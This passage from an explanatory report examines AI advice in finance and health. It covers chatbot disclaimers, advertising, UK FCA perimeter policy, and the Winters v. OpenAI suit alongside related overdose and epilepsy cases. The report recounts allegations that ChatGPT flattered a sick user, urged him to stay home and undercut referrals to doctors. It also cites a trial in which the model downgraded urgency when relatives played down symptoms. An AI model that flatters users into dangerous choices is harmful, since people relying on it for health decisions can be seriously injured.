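The result for images is less reliable. Sharma and colleagues report that the rate of disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. But they also report that Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models from 2025, gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin photographs. Even if the other three models had given none, the average for 2025 would be about 10%.

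The disclaimers had never matched the danger very well. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model from 2022, included them in 80.7% of answers about mental health but only 13.7% of those about emergencies and 0.3% of those about medication safety. The woman with the shadow in her eye probably would not have seen one in 2022 either.

Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements about the model's own limits, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". They did not count suggestions to see a doctor, which might have been more useful to a user. They also reached the models through the developer interface, so they would have missed any fixed notice a company displays around the conversation in its own app.

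These models are all old now, but the 2026 audit by Escher and colleagues covers newer ones. It concerns legal advice and counts referrals instead of disclaimers. Most responses suggested a lawyer, so chatbots may have kept recommending professionals after they stopped describing their own limits. These referrals became rarer after the first exchange, and the complaint in *Winters v. OpenAI* similarly alleges that disclaimers faded in one user's chats.

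### Whether disclaimers change what people do

Sharma and colleagues recommend that every medical answer include a disclaimer adapted to the seriousness of the case. These two requirements may conflict, because users who see a warning on every answer about a blister or a cough may have stopped reading warnings by the time they ask about a detached retina.

Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, looked for this kind of fatigue in a survey of 52 people, who read short texts about finance, health and AI. Some texts had no disclaimer, while others had one in small type at the end, in bold at the end or in a banner at the top. Readers generally trusted the texts, and the disclaimer's position made no significant difference to how much they thought it had influenced them. A few took an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty, as clients sometimes do with a disclosed commission.

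The survey is weak evidence about AI advice. Its AI texts contained general information about AI systems, not recommendations from a chatbot, and nobody had to act on them. Participants also rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 when the text had no disclaimer, compared with 3.40 when it had a bold one, so the ratings probably measured something other than the disclaimer's influence.

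An earlier experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), did measure behaviour. It had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with its answers less often and were right more often. Unlike a standard notice, doubt about a particular answer gives the reader a reason to check that answer. But it helps only if the system is less confident when it is wrong. A chatbot that is confidently wrong about a pension rule will not warn the driver to check it.

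### Advertising inside assistants

Advertising gives an AI company a financial interest in what its users decide. Suppose the retired nurse asks a chatbot whether to roll over her savings, and an advertisement for an annuity appears below the answer. She can see from the label that an insurer paid for the advertisement, but not whether the prospect of selling more advertisements has affected the answer, for example by making the chatbot mention annuities sooner or keep the conversation going.

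In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements with American adults on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans. It said that they would appear below the answers with a clear label, that advertisers would not influence the answers, and that no advertisements would appear near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health or politics. Anthropic said the following month that Claude would carry no advertising. The ChatGPT users who see advertisements are likely to be those who can least afford a human adviser.

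Payment can also affect the order in which an assistant presents products. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said that merchants would pay a fee on each sale and that it would not favour their products in the results. But it also said that when ranking merchants that sold the same item, it would consider whether each offered checkout in ChatGPT, along with price, quality and availability. This may do little harm to someone buying identical goods, but a similar preference among annuities, which differ and are expensive to leave, could cost the nurse thousands of dollars.

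If a company truthfully promises that payments do not affect its model's answers, that promise is more useful than a disclosed conflict, because the user has no bias to allow for. Users cannot check such a promise, but an auditor could run the same model with and without the advertising data and compare the answers. The SEC's withdrawn rule would have encouraged the same test for commission data. The test would miss any influence the company had already trained into the model, so the auditor would also need access to the training targets.

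### Disclosure laws for AI advisors

California has banned AI systems from posing as licensed health professionals. The governor approved the ban on 11 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. CalMatters writes in its summary of the bill that an AI system may not use terms, letters or phrases implying that its advice comes from a licensed human. The ban covers advertising and the system's own output, and each prohibited use is a separate violation.

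The boards that license health professionals enforce the law. They can seek an injunction or restraining order (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025). The Medical Board of California (2025) planned to have a code for tracking complaints under the law by January 2026.

The law prohibits a particular deception but does not regulate the advice. A chatbot that told the woman to rest her eyes over the weekend would break the law if it called itself "Dr Lee, MD", but not if it had an ordinary product name.

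The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's summary, companies that provide AI systems must design them so that people know when they are interacting with one. The Act makes an exception where this is already obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the timetable in July 2026. It gave providers until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks if their systems were already on the market before 2 August. It also delayed the Act's stricter requirements for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not postpone the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI.

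The Commission has also written guidelines on Article 50. Its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) records that the Commission approved the content on 20 July but would formally adopt the guidelines only when all the translations were ready. Article 50's duties do not depend on the guidelines.

Article 50 and the Californian ban deal mainly with whether the user knows that the advisor is a machine. Neither requires a chatbot's maker to explain how it earns money from the advice, how often such advice is wrong, or who would compensate the user for a mistake. Licensed financial firms must disclose their conflicts, but the maker of a general-purpose chatbot usually isn't one.

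Someone other than the chatbot's maker could give the warning about compensation. Before releasing the bus driver's money, his pension scheme could ask whether he had relied on an AI system and tell him that he might have no claim if its advice was wrong. He would hear this from an organisation with no commission at stake, while he could still keep his pension. The woman with the shadow in her eye would get no such warning, because she could stay at home without involving anyone else.

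## Britain's financial regulator and general-purpose chatbots

The Financial Conduct Authority wants chatbot makers to warn British users about the limits of the financial advice their systems give. It can only ask, because it considers general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to be outside its regulatory perimeter. A saver who gets a bad answer about a pension from a chatbot cannot turn to the ombudsman and compensation fund that are available to clients of licensed advisers.

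### Why general-purpose chatbots are outside the perimeter

British law regulates financial activities rather than types of company. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, anyone who carries on one of the listed activities in the UK as a business generally needs permission. In *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the FCA's board, Mills (2026) notes that this applies whether the business is a bank, a technology firm "or even a dentist". Government and Parliament decide which activities are listed, and the FCA can only recommend changes. Financial advice is on the list, but guidance that only informs people or narrows their options generally is not.

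The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) first covered general-purpose chatbots in its perimeter report in March 2026. It wrote that these tools respond to all kinds of prompts but "aren't set up" to help with financial advice, and that people who use them are not receiving regulated advice. It also wrote that a language model deployed specifically to give financial advice "likely falls within the perimeter".

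The FCA is therefore considering a tool's purpose, which is hard to reconcile with a regulatory perimeter based on activities. A company that put a model into an app called Pension Coach would probably need permission to give answers that the same model already gives in its maker's app.

The perimeter report separates problems that need a change in the law from other issues outside the perimeter, and puts chatbots in the second group. According to Slaughter and May's *Financial Regulation Weekly Bulletin* (2026), the FCA asked the government to act in 15 other areas.

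### One pension question through three channels

The bus driver could not leave a guaranteed pension worth more than £30,000 on a chatbot's advice alone, because he would still have to consult a regulated adviser. Most other pension decisions do not require this. Suppose he lives in England, earns £30,000 a year and also has £80,000 in a defined contribution pot, and he wants to know whether to cash it all in now.

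A quarter of the pot would be tax-free. The other £60,000 would count as income for that year, and he would pay about £20,000 in tax on it. If he withdrew the money in four equal yearly amounts, he would pay about £12,000 in total. He could not cancel the tax bill if he later regretted the withdrawal, so a bad answer would cost him about £8,000.

A licensed adviser would have to follow the suitability rule, and would probably charge him for the advice.

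Targeted support, which began in April 2026, lets authorised firms make suggestions designed for groups of customers with common characteristics. A pension provider might create a group for people in their fifties who are still working and want to cash in a large pot, and suggest that they spread the withdrawals over several years. The suggestion would have to suit the group, but the provider would not work out each customer's tax bill.

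A general-purpose chatbot could ask for his salary, calculate the tax and tell him exactly how much to withdraw each year. This advice might be more personal than his provider's suggestion, but he would have the least protection if he relied on it.

| | Licensed adviser | Targeted support | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What he receives | A recommendation fitted to him | A suggestion designed for people like him | Anything from general information to a personal recommendation |
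| Duty under FCA rules | Suitability rule, and a duty to act to deliver good outcomes | The suggestion must suit the group, and the firm must act to deliver good outcomes | None |
| If the answer is bad | Complain to the firm, then to the Financial Ombudsman Service | Complain to the firm, then to the Financial Ombudsman Service | Sue the maker or rely on consumer law |
| If the company fails | Financial Services Compensation Scheme | Financial Services Compensation Scheme | No compensation fund |

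The ombudsman has confirmed that advice from unregulated AI platforms is outside its remit. Slaughter and May also report that the ombudsman is aware that consumer groups such as Citizens Advice are already seeing problems with financial advice from AI.

Mills notes that consumer protection law may sometimes provide redress instead. But the Law Commission found that this law's effectiveness can depend on context and that it may need reform. A negligence claim would be difficult too, because the driver's loss is purely economic.

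### Surveys of trust and mistaken beliefs

In April 2026, researchers commissioned by the FCA surveyed 5,026 people who use retail financial services. About 26% trusted general-purpose tools for financial advice. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the researchers also described to respondents a case in which such a tool gave advice about investment options. Only 40% of respondents correctly identified that there would be no formal route to recourse in that case.

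The share of respondents who both trust chatbots and misunderstand the protection could be anywhere from zero to 26%, because these figures don't give the overlap. It would be about 16% (0.26 × 0.60) if the misunderstanding were equally common among those who trust chatbots and those who don't.

On 24 July the FCA surveyed 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering buying some. About 80% of the less experienced investors had used AI to help with investing, and 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. The 44% figure would have a margin of error of about four percentage points even if all 666 people were a random sample and answered that question. The survey left out people close to retirement, who often have the most to lose from a bad pension decision.

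### The Mills Review

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. He drew on 140 written submissions and the April survey, and published his review on 6 July 2026. It includes a scale of autonomy based on the role left to the human.

| Level | Human's role | What the AI does | Example from the review |
|---|---|---|---|
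| 1 | Operator | Helps on request | Summarises a product's terms |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and acts with the human | Compares savings products as the user refines the search |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads, with guidance from the human | Builds a plan for switching products and asks for preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Acts, but needs approval for key steps | Prepares a transfer for approval |
| 5 | Observer | Acts while the human monitors | Carries out approved actions and logs them |

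Mills concluded that the regulatory framework "remains sound". FCA rules focus on outcomes, so they can apply whether a firm uses people or software, and respondents to the review wanted clarity about the existing rules rather than different ones. He expects more difficulty at levels 4 and 5, where someone who consents once may not understand the thousands of small decisions an agent then makes, and may notice the harm only after it has happened.

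The scale measures who acts rather than how much damage a decision can do. If the driver follows a chatbot's recommendation and cashes in his pot himself, the AI has reached only level 3, but he still loses £8,000. An agent that moves his spare cash between instant-access savings accounts may operate at level 5, yet its mistakes are easy to reverse. Mills expects firms to automate routine, reversible tasks more freely and to put stronger controls on valuable transactions, but the driver used a chatbot outside the regulated firms where those controls would apply.

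Mills also found that AI is already putting pressure on the perimeter at the lower levels, because chatbots can influence decisions without clearly carrying on a regulated activity. He warned that referral fees and paid placement could make this harder to police. A chatbot maker paid when users moved their pensions would have much the same incentive as the British Steel advisers.

His first recommendation was a review of general-purpose chatbots within three to six months, so by 6 January 2027 at the latest. The reviewers would study how people use chatbots for pensions, savings, mortgages and debt. They would also examine how the law on advice applies to a conversation, and whether the maker of a general-purpose tool gives advice "by way of business". The FCA could then amend its guidance, recommend that the government change the regulatory perimeter, or keep the current approach.

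### The FCA's request for disclaimers

The FCA was already under pressure to do more. Parliament's Treasury Committee warned of "potentially serious harm" to consumers and the financial system (Freshfields, 2026). It wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to firms' use of AI. On 30 April, a Treasury minister and the FCA's chief executive agreed to work together to understand AI's effect on the regulatory perimeter (HM Treasury, 2026).

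Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, set out its response in a speech on 19 October, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026). *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026) reports that she asked AI providers to explain the limits of their models' financial information and advice through "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers". The FCA gave no deadline for this.

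Rusu also said that the FCA was incorporating six of Mills's seven recommendations into its current work. On the same day, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice that introduced no new requirements. EconoTimes reports that the FCA considers regulated firms responsible for AI services they buy from others.

The FCA does not intend to seek new legislation. Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reports that Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, called this the "appropriate proportionate response" on 22 October. It also reports that Rusu had told her audience the answer was "not simply to expand our remit" but to make the existing boundary clear. The FCA is therefore unlikely to recommend changing the perimeter soon, although the time Mills allowed for a review had not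 run out.

On 24 November 2026, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI*, which sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. A technology company outside the FCA's regulatory perimeter does not break its rules by ignoring these expectations. But arranging investment deals is a regulated activity, so a company whose agent sets up a pension purchase as well as recommending the pension may find it harder to stay outside the perimeter.

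A clear disclaimer might correct the mistaken beliefs found in the surveys. There is much less evidence that disclaimers change what people do, and the driver would still have no ombudsman to complain to.

### Whether chatbots already breach the perimeter

Some lawyers doubt that the FCA has drawn the boundary correctly. Gareth Fatchett, of FS Legal Solicitors, argues that its conclusion deserves serious scrutiny, but accepts that there are "genuine legal complications" (Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*).

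The driver's conversation shows why a breach is plausible. He gives the chatbot his salary and the size of his pot, and it tells him how much to withdraw. That looks like a personal recommendation, and the company behind the chatbot may charge him a subscription. Since 2018, most authorised firms have given regulated investment advice only when they make a personal recommendation. The legal test is wider for a company without FCA permission, which can give regulated advice just by advising an investor on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment.

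A court would have to decide whether a model's output counts as advice given by its maker, which may not know the conversation took place, and whether a company whose product covers every subject is in the business of advising on investments. Many answers, such as a general comparison of shares with bonds, would still fall outside the regulatory perimeter because they do not concern a particular investment.

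If a court did find a breach, the cost might fall on a company other than the chatbot's developer. Section 27 of the 2000 Act can release people from agreements they made with authorised firms because of unauthorised advice. In *Adams v Options* (2021), an unauthorised introducer had persuaded a man to move his savings to a pension provider. The Court of Appeal allowed him to recover his money from the provider, although it had given him no advice. Someone who moved a pension on a chatbot's advice might try the same claim against the new provider. A court can still enforce such an agreement if that would be fair, taking into account whether the provider knew about the breach.

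### Access to advice and the case for proportion

Only about 9% of British consumers use traditional financial advice, so most people who ask a chatbot about a pension probably would not have paid an adviser instead. If chatbot makers responded to regulation by refusing financial questions, many of their users would have nobody to ask. Mills thinks AI could reach people whom neither advisers nor targeted support serve well. *AI and retail investment*, by the trade body UKCFA, argues that harm increases if regulation makes the safe route harder to use than the risky one.

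This is a good argument for keeping chatbots available, but not for leaving their users without redress. Suppose ten people in the driver's position ask a chatbot about their pots. It persuades nine not to cash in, saving each £8,000, and persuades the tenth to cash in, costing him £8,000. The group is £64,000 better off, but the tenth person has no fund to claim from. A contribution of £800 for each user would cover his loss. Authorised firms already pay a levy for this purpose, but chatbot makers outside the perimeter do not.

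The nine-to-one ratio is invented. The FCA's surveys measured what people use, trust and believe, not whether the chatbots' answers were right. If chatbots misled users as often as they helped them, wider access would do very little good.

The FCA also has options between a disclaimer and full authorisation. Under the Designated Activities Regime, the Treasury can bring a specific activity under regulation without requiring the companies involved to become authorised. It could, for example, designate recommendations to cash in or transfer a pension, but not answers to questions about household budgets. Once the Treasury had done this, the FCA could require makers to test their models on such cases. Mills also recommended that the FCA consider asking for direct powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, where it now depends on the competition regulator.

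Another approach is to let regulated firms give more personal help. Firms told Mills that the rules prevent them from matching the personalised support that unregulated AI platforms offer. He suggested that the FCA revisit the limits on targeted support if AI becomes more capable and less prone to error. The driver's pension provider could then calculate his tax bill and recommend a withdrawal plan, as a chatbot does, and he could complain to the ombudsman if the plan was wrong.

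## Winters v. OpenAI and advice to delay medical care

Bad medical advice, including advice to wait, can do harm that no payment repairs. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, alleges that ChatGPT told him for weeks to rest at home in a recliner when he needed a hospital. In July 2026 he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*, citing Futurism, describes his suit as the first known attempt to hold the maker of a general-purpose chatbot liable for harmful medical advice. However, the parents of a student who died of an overdose had made a similar argument in May.

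### What Winters alleges

Nearly all the public facts come from his complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc*, and no court has tested them.

Winters began using ChatGPT in June 2024, after two years of seeing doctors who, he says, largely dismissed his symptoms. In October he asked why part of his thigh went numb. ChatGPT listed possible causes and told him to consult a healthcare provider. When he asked about a prostate test in February 2025, it interpreted the result itself, asked for more personal details and offered him a treatment plan. By March it was setting daily doses for his supplements.

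On 8 June 2025 he became dizzy while giving a sermon and had to stop. Paramedics examined him and thought he was stable. ChatGPT attributed the dizziness to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that regulate blood pressure and heart rate, and told him he was already doing "90%" of what a specialist clinic would recommend. Two days later he was too dizzy to stand and crawled to the bathroom. He sent ChatGPT a photograph showing how far he was from his recliner, and it explained how to get back to it but did not tell him to seek help.

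When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, ChatGPT called his choice "incredibly brave". About two weeks before his collapse, it told him his condition would become serious only after another eight to ten episodes. Hours before the collapse, he told ChatGPT that his groin was tender, and it described this as "not something dangerous".

On the morning of 13 July, Winters called an ambulance. The hospital found a massive pulmonary embolism (blood clots blocking arteries in his lungs). His doctors attributed it to lack of movement, and one wrote that he did not believe Winters had dysautonomia. Winters survived, but says he lost his job, his ministry and his home.

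His lawyers allege that the advice to see a professional disappeared as ChatGPT gained his trust. The audit by Escher and colleagues found a similar pattern, with most chatbots suggesting a lawyer less often after the first exchange. But his lawyers' own account shows that "disappeared" is too strong. In June 2025 ChatGPT mentioned talking to a neurologist, then gave its own analysis. It also told Winters that certain drugs could help "with a skilled provider", then added that he could probably recover without them. Counting disclaimers would miss this problem, because a referral does little good if the next sentence makes it seem unnecessary.

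### The eight claims and the state of the litigation

Winters makes these claims:

1. Strict liability for a defective design, because OpenAI made ChatGPT flattering and humanlike and did not make it end conversations during medical crises.
2. Strict liability for failing to warn users, beyond a small label saying that ChatGPT can make mistakes.
3. Negligent design.
4. Negligent failure to warn.
5. Negligence through breaking California's laws against practising medicine without a licence and against AI systems that pose as licensed professionals.
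6. Unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices.
7. Negligent undertaking, against Altman alone, for allegedly taking charge of safety testing and cutting it short.
8. Invasion of privacy under California's constitution, for allegedly manipulating his thinking.

For the fifth claim, Winters will have to rely mainly on the older ban on unlicensed practice, because the law on posing as a professional took effect on 1 January 2026, more than five months after the embolism. In parts of the complaint, his lawyers also request damages that belong to the estates of people who have died, which suggests that they reused text from other suits, though they can correct this.

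Besides damages, Winters wants the court to make OpenAI suspend its consumer health products, including ChatGPT Health (launched in January 2026), until independent auditors find them safe. He also wants ChatGPT to refuse all requests for diagnosis or treatment, and to end a conversation automatically when the user needs immediate medical help. That last order would depend on ChatGPT recognising an emergency, which it allegedly failed to do for five weeks.

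OpenAI's main defense in the related California suits is that ChatGPT is a service, so the stricter rules on products do not apply, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In a Florida case about a mass shooting, OpenAI argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports.

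The San Francisco court began coordinating twelve suits against OpenAI in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December he had 33 suits before him, most of them about suicide or psychological harm. Winters filed in the same court and makes the same product claims, so his suit is an obvious candidate to join them. Whether ChatGPT is a product remains in dispute.

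Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly alleging that it made unfounded claims of safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists dangerous medical advice among the harms the states allege. A state that proves deception may not have to show that a particular answer injured a particular person, which is the hardest part of Winters's case.

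### What a doctor would have owed him

A doctor in California must use the skill and care that reasonably careful doctors would use in the same circumstances. For a man who has been dizzy for weeks and hardly leaves his chair, that would probably include considering a blood clot. Doctors often use a checklist called the Wells score to estimate how likely an embolism is. It gives 1.5 points for at least three days of immobility, 1.5 for a pulse above 100 and 3 for signs of a clot in the leg, among other items. A total above 4 normally leads to a scan. By July Winters would have scored 1.5 for immobility, and 4.5 if a doctor had examined his sore groin and found that the leg was also swollen. ChatGPT could not examine the leg, but it could have asked about swelling and told him why it mattered.

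The doctor would also have had to explain the risks of staying in the chair. The leading British case on informed consent is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, had a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby was born with severe disabilities. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about the material risks of a recommended treatment and about reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this patient would.

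*Truman v. Thomas* (1980) binds Californian courts, unlike *Montgomery*, and fits Winters even better. In *Truman*, a woman repeatedly declined a smear test and later died of cervical cancer. The California Supreme Court held that a doctor must explain the danger of refusing a test as well as the danger of having one. A chatbot cannot withhold treatment until the patient agrees, as a doctor can, but the duty in *Truman* requires only an explanation, so it would be easier to extend to chatbots.

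A doctor who sends a patient home should also say which symptoms mean he should come back, and how soon. British doctors call this safety-netting. ChatGPT gave Winters a threshold of eight to ten more episodes, which meant that a man already crawling to the bathroom was to get much worse before seeking care. Winters alleges that he repeatedly asked whether ChatGPT was sure he didn't need a doctor, and that nothing he wrote led OpenAI to intervene.

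### Obstacles to a claim against a chatbot maker

A doctor's duties arise from treating a patient, so they do not automatically apply to OpenAI. Winters relies on the general duty to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable injury. He has a good argument that his injury was foreseeable, since his lawyers cite OpenAI's figure that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. Unlike the victims of the Florida gunman, he was also the user, and he described his symptoms as they developed.

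The licensing law could make negligence easier to prove, because California courts can presume negligence when someone breaks a safety law. New York's highest court rejected a similar inference in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), in which a patient blamed an unlicensed chiropractor for her paralysis. The court reasoned that a missing licence did not show that the treatment was bad, although New York's legislature later changed the rule. A California court that followed this reasoning would want proof that the advice itself was careless. The hospital's rejection of ChatGPT's diagnosis would help, but it might not be enough, because a diagnosis can be wrong without being negligent.

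The dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product matters mainly for the two strict liability claims. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court, applying California law, held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished them from aeronautical charts, which pilots use as technical tools, and suggested that software that fails to work as designed might also count as a product.

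American judges have since disagreed about whether newer technology counts as a product. In 2023, a California judge treated Facebook as a service in *Jacobs v. Meta*, while a federal judge examined the individual features of social media platforms and found that some resembled products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, another federal judge let product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The companies settled before an appeals court could review that ruling. The European Union has avoided the question by including software in its new product liability rules.

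Winters complains about features such as flattery and a memory of past chats, but these hurt him only through what ChatGPT wrote. A court that separates design from content will struggle to classify the advice to stay in his chair as one or the other. If the court finds that ChatGPT is a service, his negligence claims can still go ahead, as they would against a doctor.

Causation is probably his biggest obstacle. He must show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in his injury, and there are two accounts of how the injury happened. His doctors attributed the embolism to immobility, in which case the recliner advice helped to cause the clots. But they also thought smaller clots might have caused his earlier dizziness, and FindLaw quotes him as saying he had symptoms of an embolism for six weeks. Six weeks before 13 July was 1 June, a week before he moved to the recliner. On this second account,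 the clots came first and ChatGPT's advice delayed their discovery.

OpenAI can dispute both accounts. Winters was often too dizzy to walk and might have stayed in the chair anyway. The paramedics had sent nobody to hospital on 8 June, so a doctor might have missed the clots too. His wife is a registered nurse and his congregation urged him to go, yet he stayed at home. His lawyers use the same facts to show how much influence ChatGPT had over him. The transcripts support that argument, because he told ChatGPT what his congregation thought and it gave him reasons to ignore their advice. A jury could also find both sides at fault. If it put the damages at $2 million and assigned Winters 40% of the fault, he would receive $1.2 million under California law.

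OpenAI tells users in its terms of use not to treat its answers as a substitute for professional advice. It also caps its liability at $100 or what the user paid in the previous year, whichever is greater. Winters first subscribed in June 2025, so the cap would limit his damages to about $100. Californian courts are reluctant to enforce such terms when someone has been badly hurt. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the state's supreme court refused to enforce a patient's agreement not to sue for negligence, which a hospital had required before admitting him. OpenAI could reply that using ChatGPT is optional in a way that hospital care for a sick man is not.

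OpenAI might also argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers as speech. The judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to accept that argument at an early stage of the case. The First Amendment does not prevent patients from suing doctors over careless advice, even though that advice also consists of words. Section 230, another American law, protects online companies from liability for what other people post. It is a poor defense for OpenAI, because OpenAI's own model wrote the replies.

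### The overdose suit

The parents of Samuel Nelson, a college student, sued OpenAI and Altman in the same court on 12 May 2026, in a case that Tech Justice Law lists as *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI Foundation*. They allege that ChatGPT "actively recommended" a mixture of Xanax, a sedative, and kratom, a plant-based drug, on the day he died of an overdose, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026).

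If that is true, causation is simpler than in *Winters*. Nelson's parents can point to one recommendation, followed by one act and a death on the same day, whereas Winters has to show what would have happened over five weeks if ChatGPT had answered differently. But Nelson chose to take the drugs, and a jury may be less sympathetic to him than to a patient looking for a diagnosis.

Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a third kind of case, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive.

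### Trials of chatbots in health decisions

Lawsuits begin with people who came to harm, so they cannot show how often chatbots give bad medical advice or how often they help. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial that Oxford researchers ran with 1,298 British adults. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups were each given a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine.

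| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a chatbot | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |

People without a chatbot chose the level of care about as well as those with one, and were better at naming conditions. The conversations help explain the gap between the two rows. Users left out important facts and did not always pick the right suggestion when a chatbot offered several. When two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, a chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

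The trial used GPT-4o, the same model as in Winters, but the participants were healthy people acting out a scenario in a short conversation. Its results imply that a chatbot's high score on medical questions is poor evidence that it is safe for patients, but they do not show that chatbots make the average person's decisions about care worse than a search engine would.

Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health in *ChatGPT Health Performance in a Structured Test of Triage Recommendations*. They varied each of 60 clinician-written cases in 16 ways, which produced 960 responses. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in just over half of the emergencies. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but in some cases of a dangerous complication of diabetes it recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two. In borderline cases, it was much more likely to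 change its recommendation, usually to less urgent care, if the description included a friend or relative playing down the symptoms.

Winters's lawyers overstate one of these results. They write that ChatGPT Health sent people to an emergency room less reliably the more acute their medical crisis was. The researchers found a pattern like that in its suicide alerts, which appeared less reliably when a user described a specific method.

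The format of the test may also have made ChatGPT Health look worse than it is. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure in the assessment of consumer health AI* (2026) repeated part of the test with 17 scenarios and five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. When the models could answer in their own words instead of choosing from four options, the share of correct recommendations for an asthma emergency rose from 48% to 80%. Across all the scenarios, it rose by only 6.4 percentage points. These models are several versions old, and written scenarios cannot show how real patients describe their symptoms or respond to the advice.

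There is better evidence of benefit when a clinician reviews the AI's advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool built on GPT-4o that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. They made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it, though patients' reported recovery did not differ significantly. OpenAI helped run the study. GPT-4o is also the model that allegedly misled Winters, but the Nairobi clinicians had examined their patients and could ignore bad suggestions.

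### Why a waiting period would have been the wrong remedy

A compulsory pause might have helped in the other two cases. Nelson would have had time to reconsider before taking the drugs, and the woman with epilepsy could have consulted a doctor before the first reduced dose. A pause would not have helped Winters, because ChatGPT was already telling him to wait. If the rule had also applied to advice to go to hospital, it would have delayed the treatment he needed.

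Doctors sometimes tell patients to wait and see, but only when the illness is likely to cause warning signs before it does serious damage. Winters's diagnosis was corrected only after an embolism nearly killed him.

Let p be the probability that a symptom is an emergency, L the extra loss from waiting and c the cost of seeing a doctor now. The patient should go now if

pL > c.

If a visit costs $3,000 and waiting with an embolism would cause the equivalent of $1 million in harm, he should go whenever the chance of an embolism exceeds 0.3%. The threshold for a cold would be far higher, because waiting with a cold does little harm.

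A rule based on this calculation would require a chatbot to ask about danger signs before advising someone with new or worsening symptoms to stay at home. The chatbot would also have to say how long to wait and what should prompt the user to seek care sooner. If the user came back feeling worse, it would have to reconsider its first answer. Winters's report that he could not stand up would then have led to a recommendation to get help.

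Such a rule could also send too many people to hospital. Each week, 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health. If the rule led 1% of them to make an unnecessary visit, doctors would see 2.3 million extra patients a week, and some patients in real danger would wait longer.

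## Utah's trials of AI that prescribes medicine

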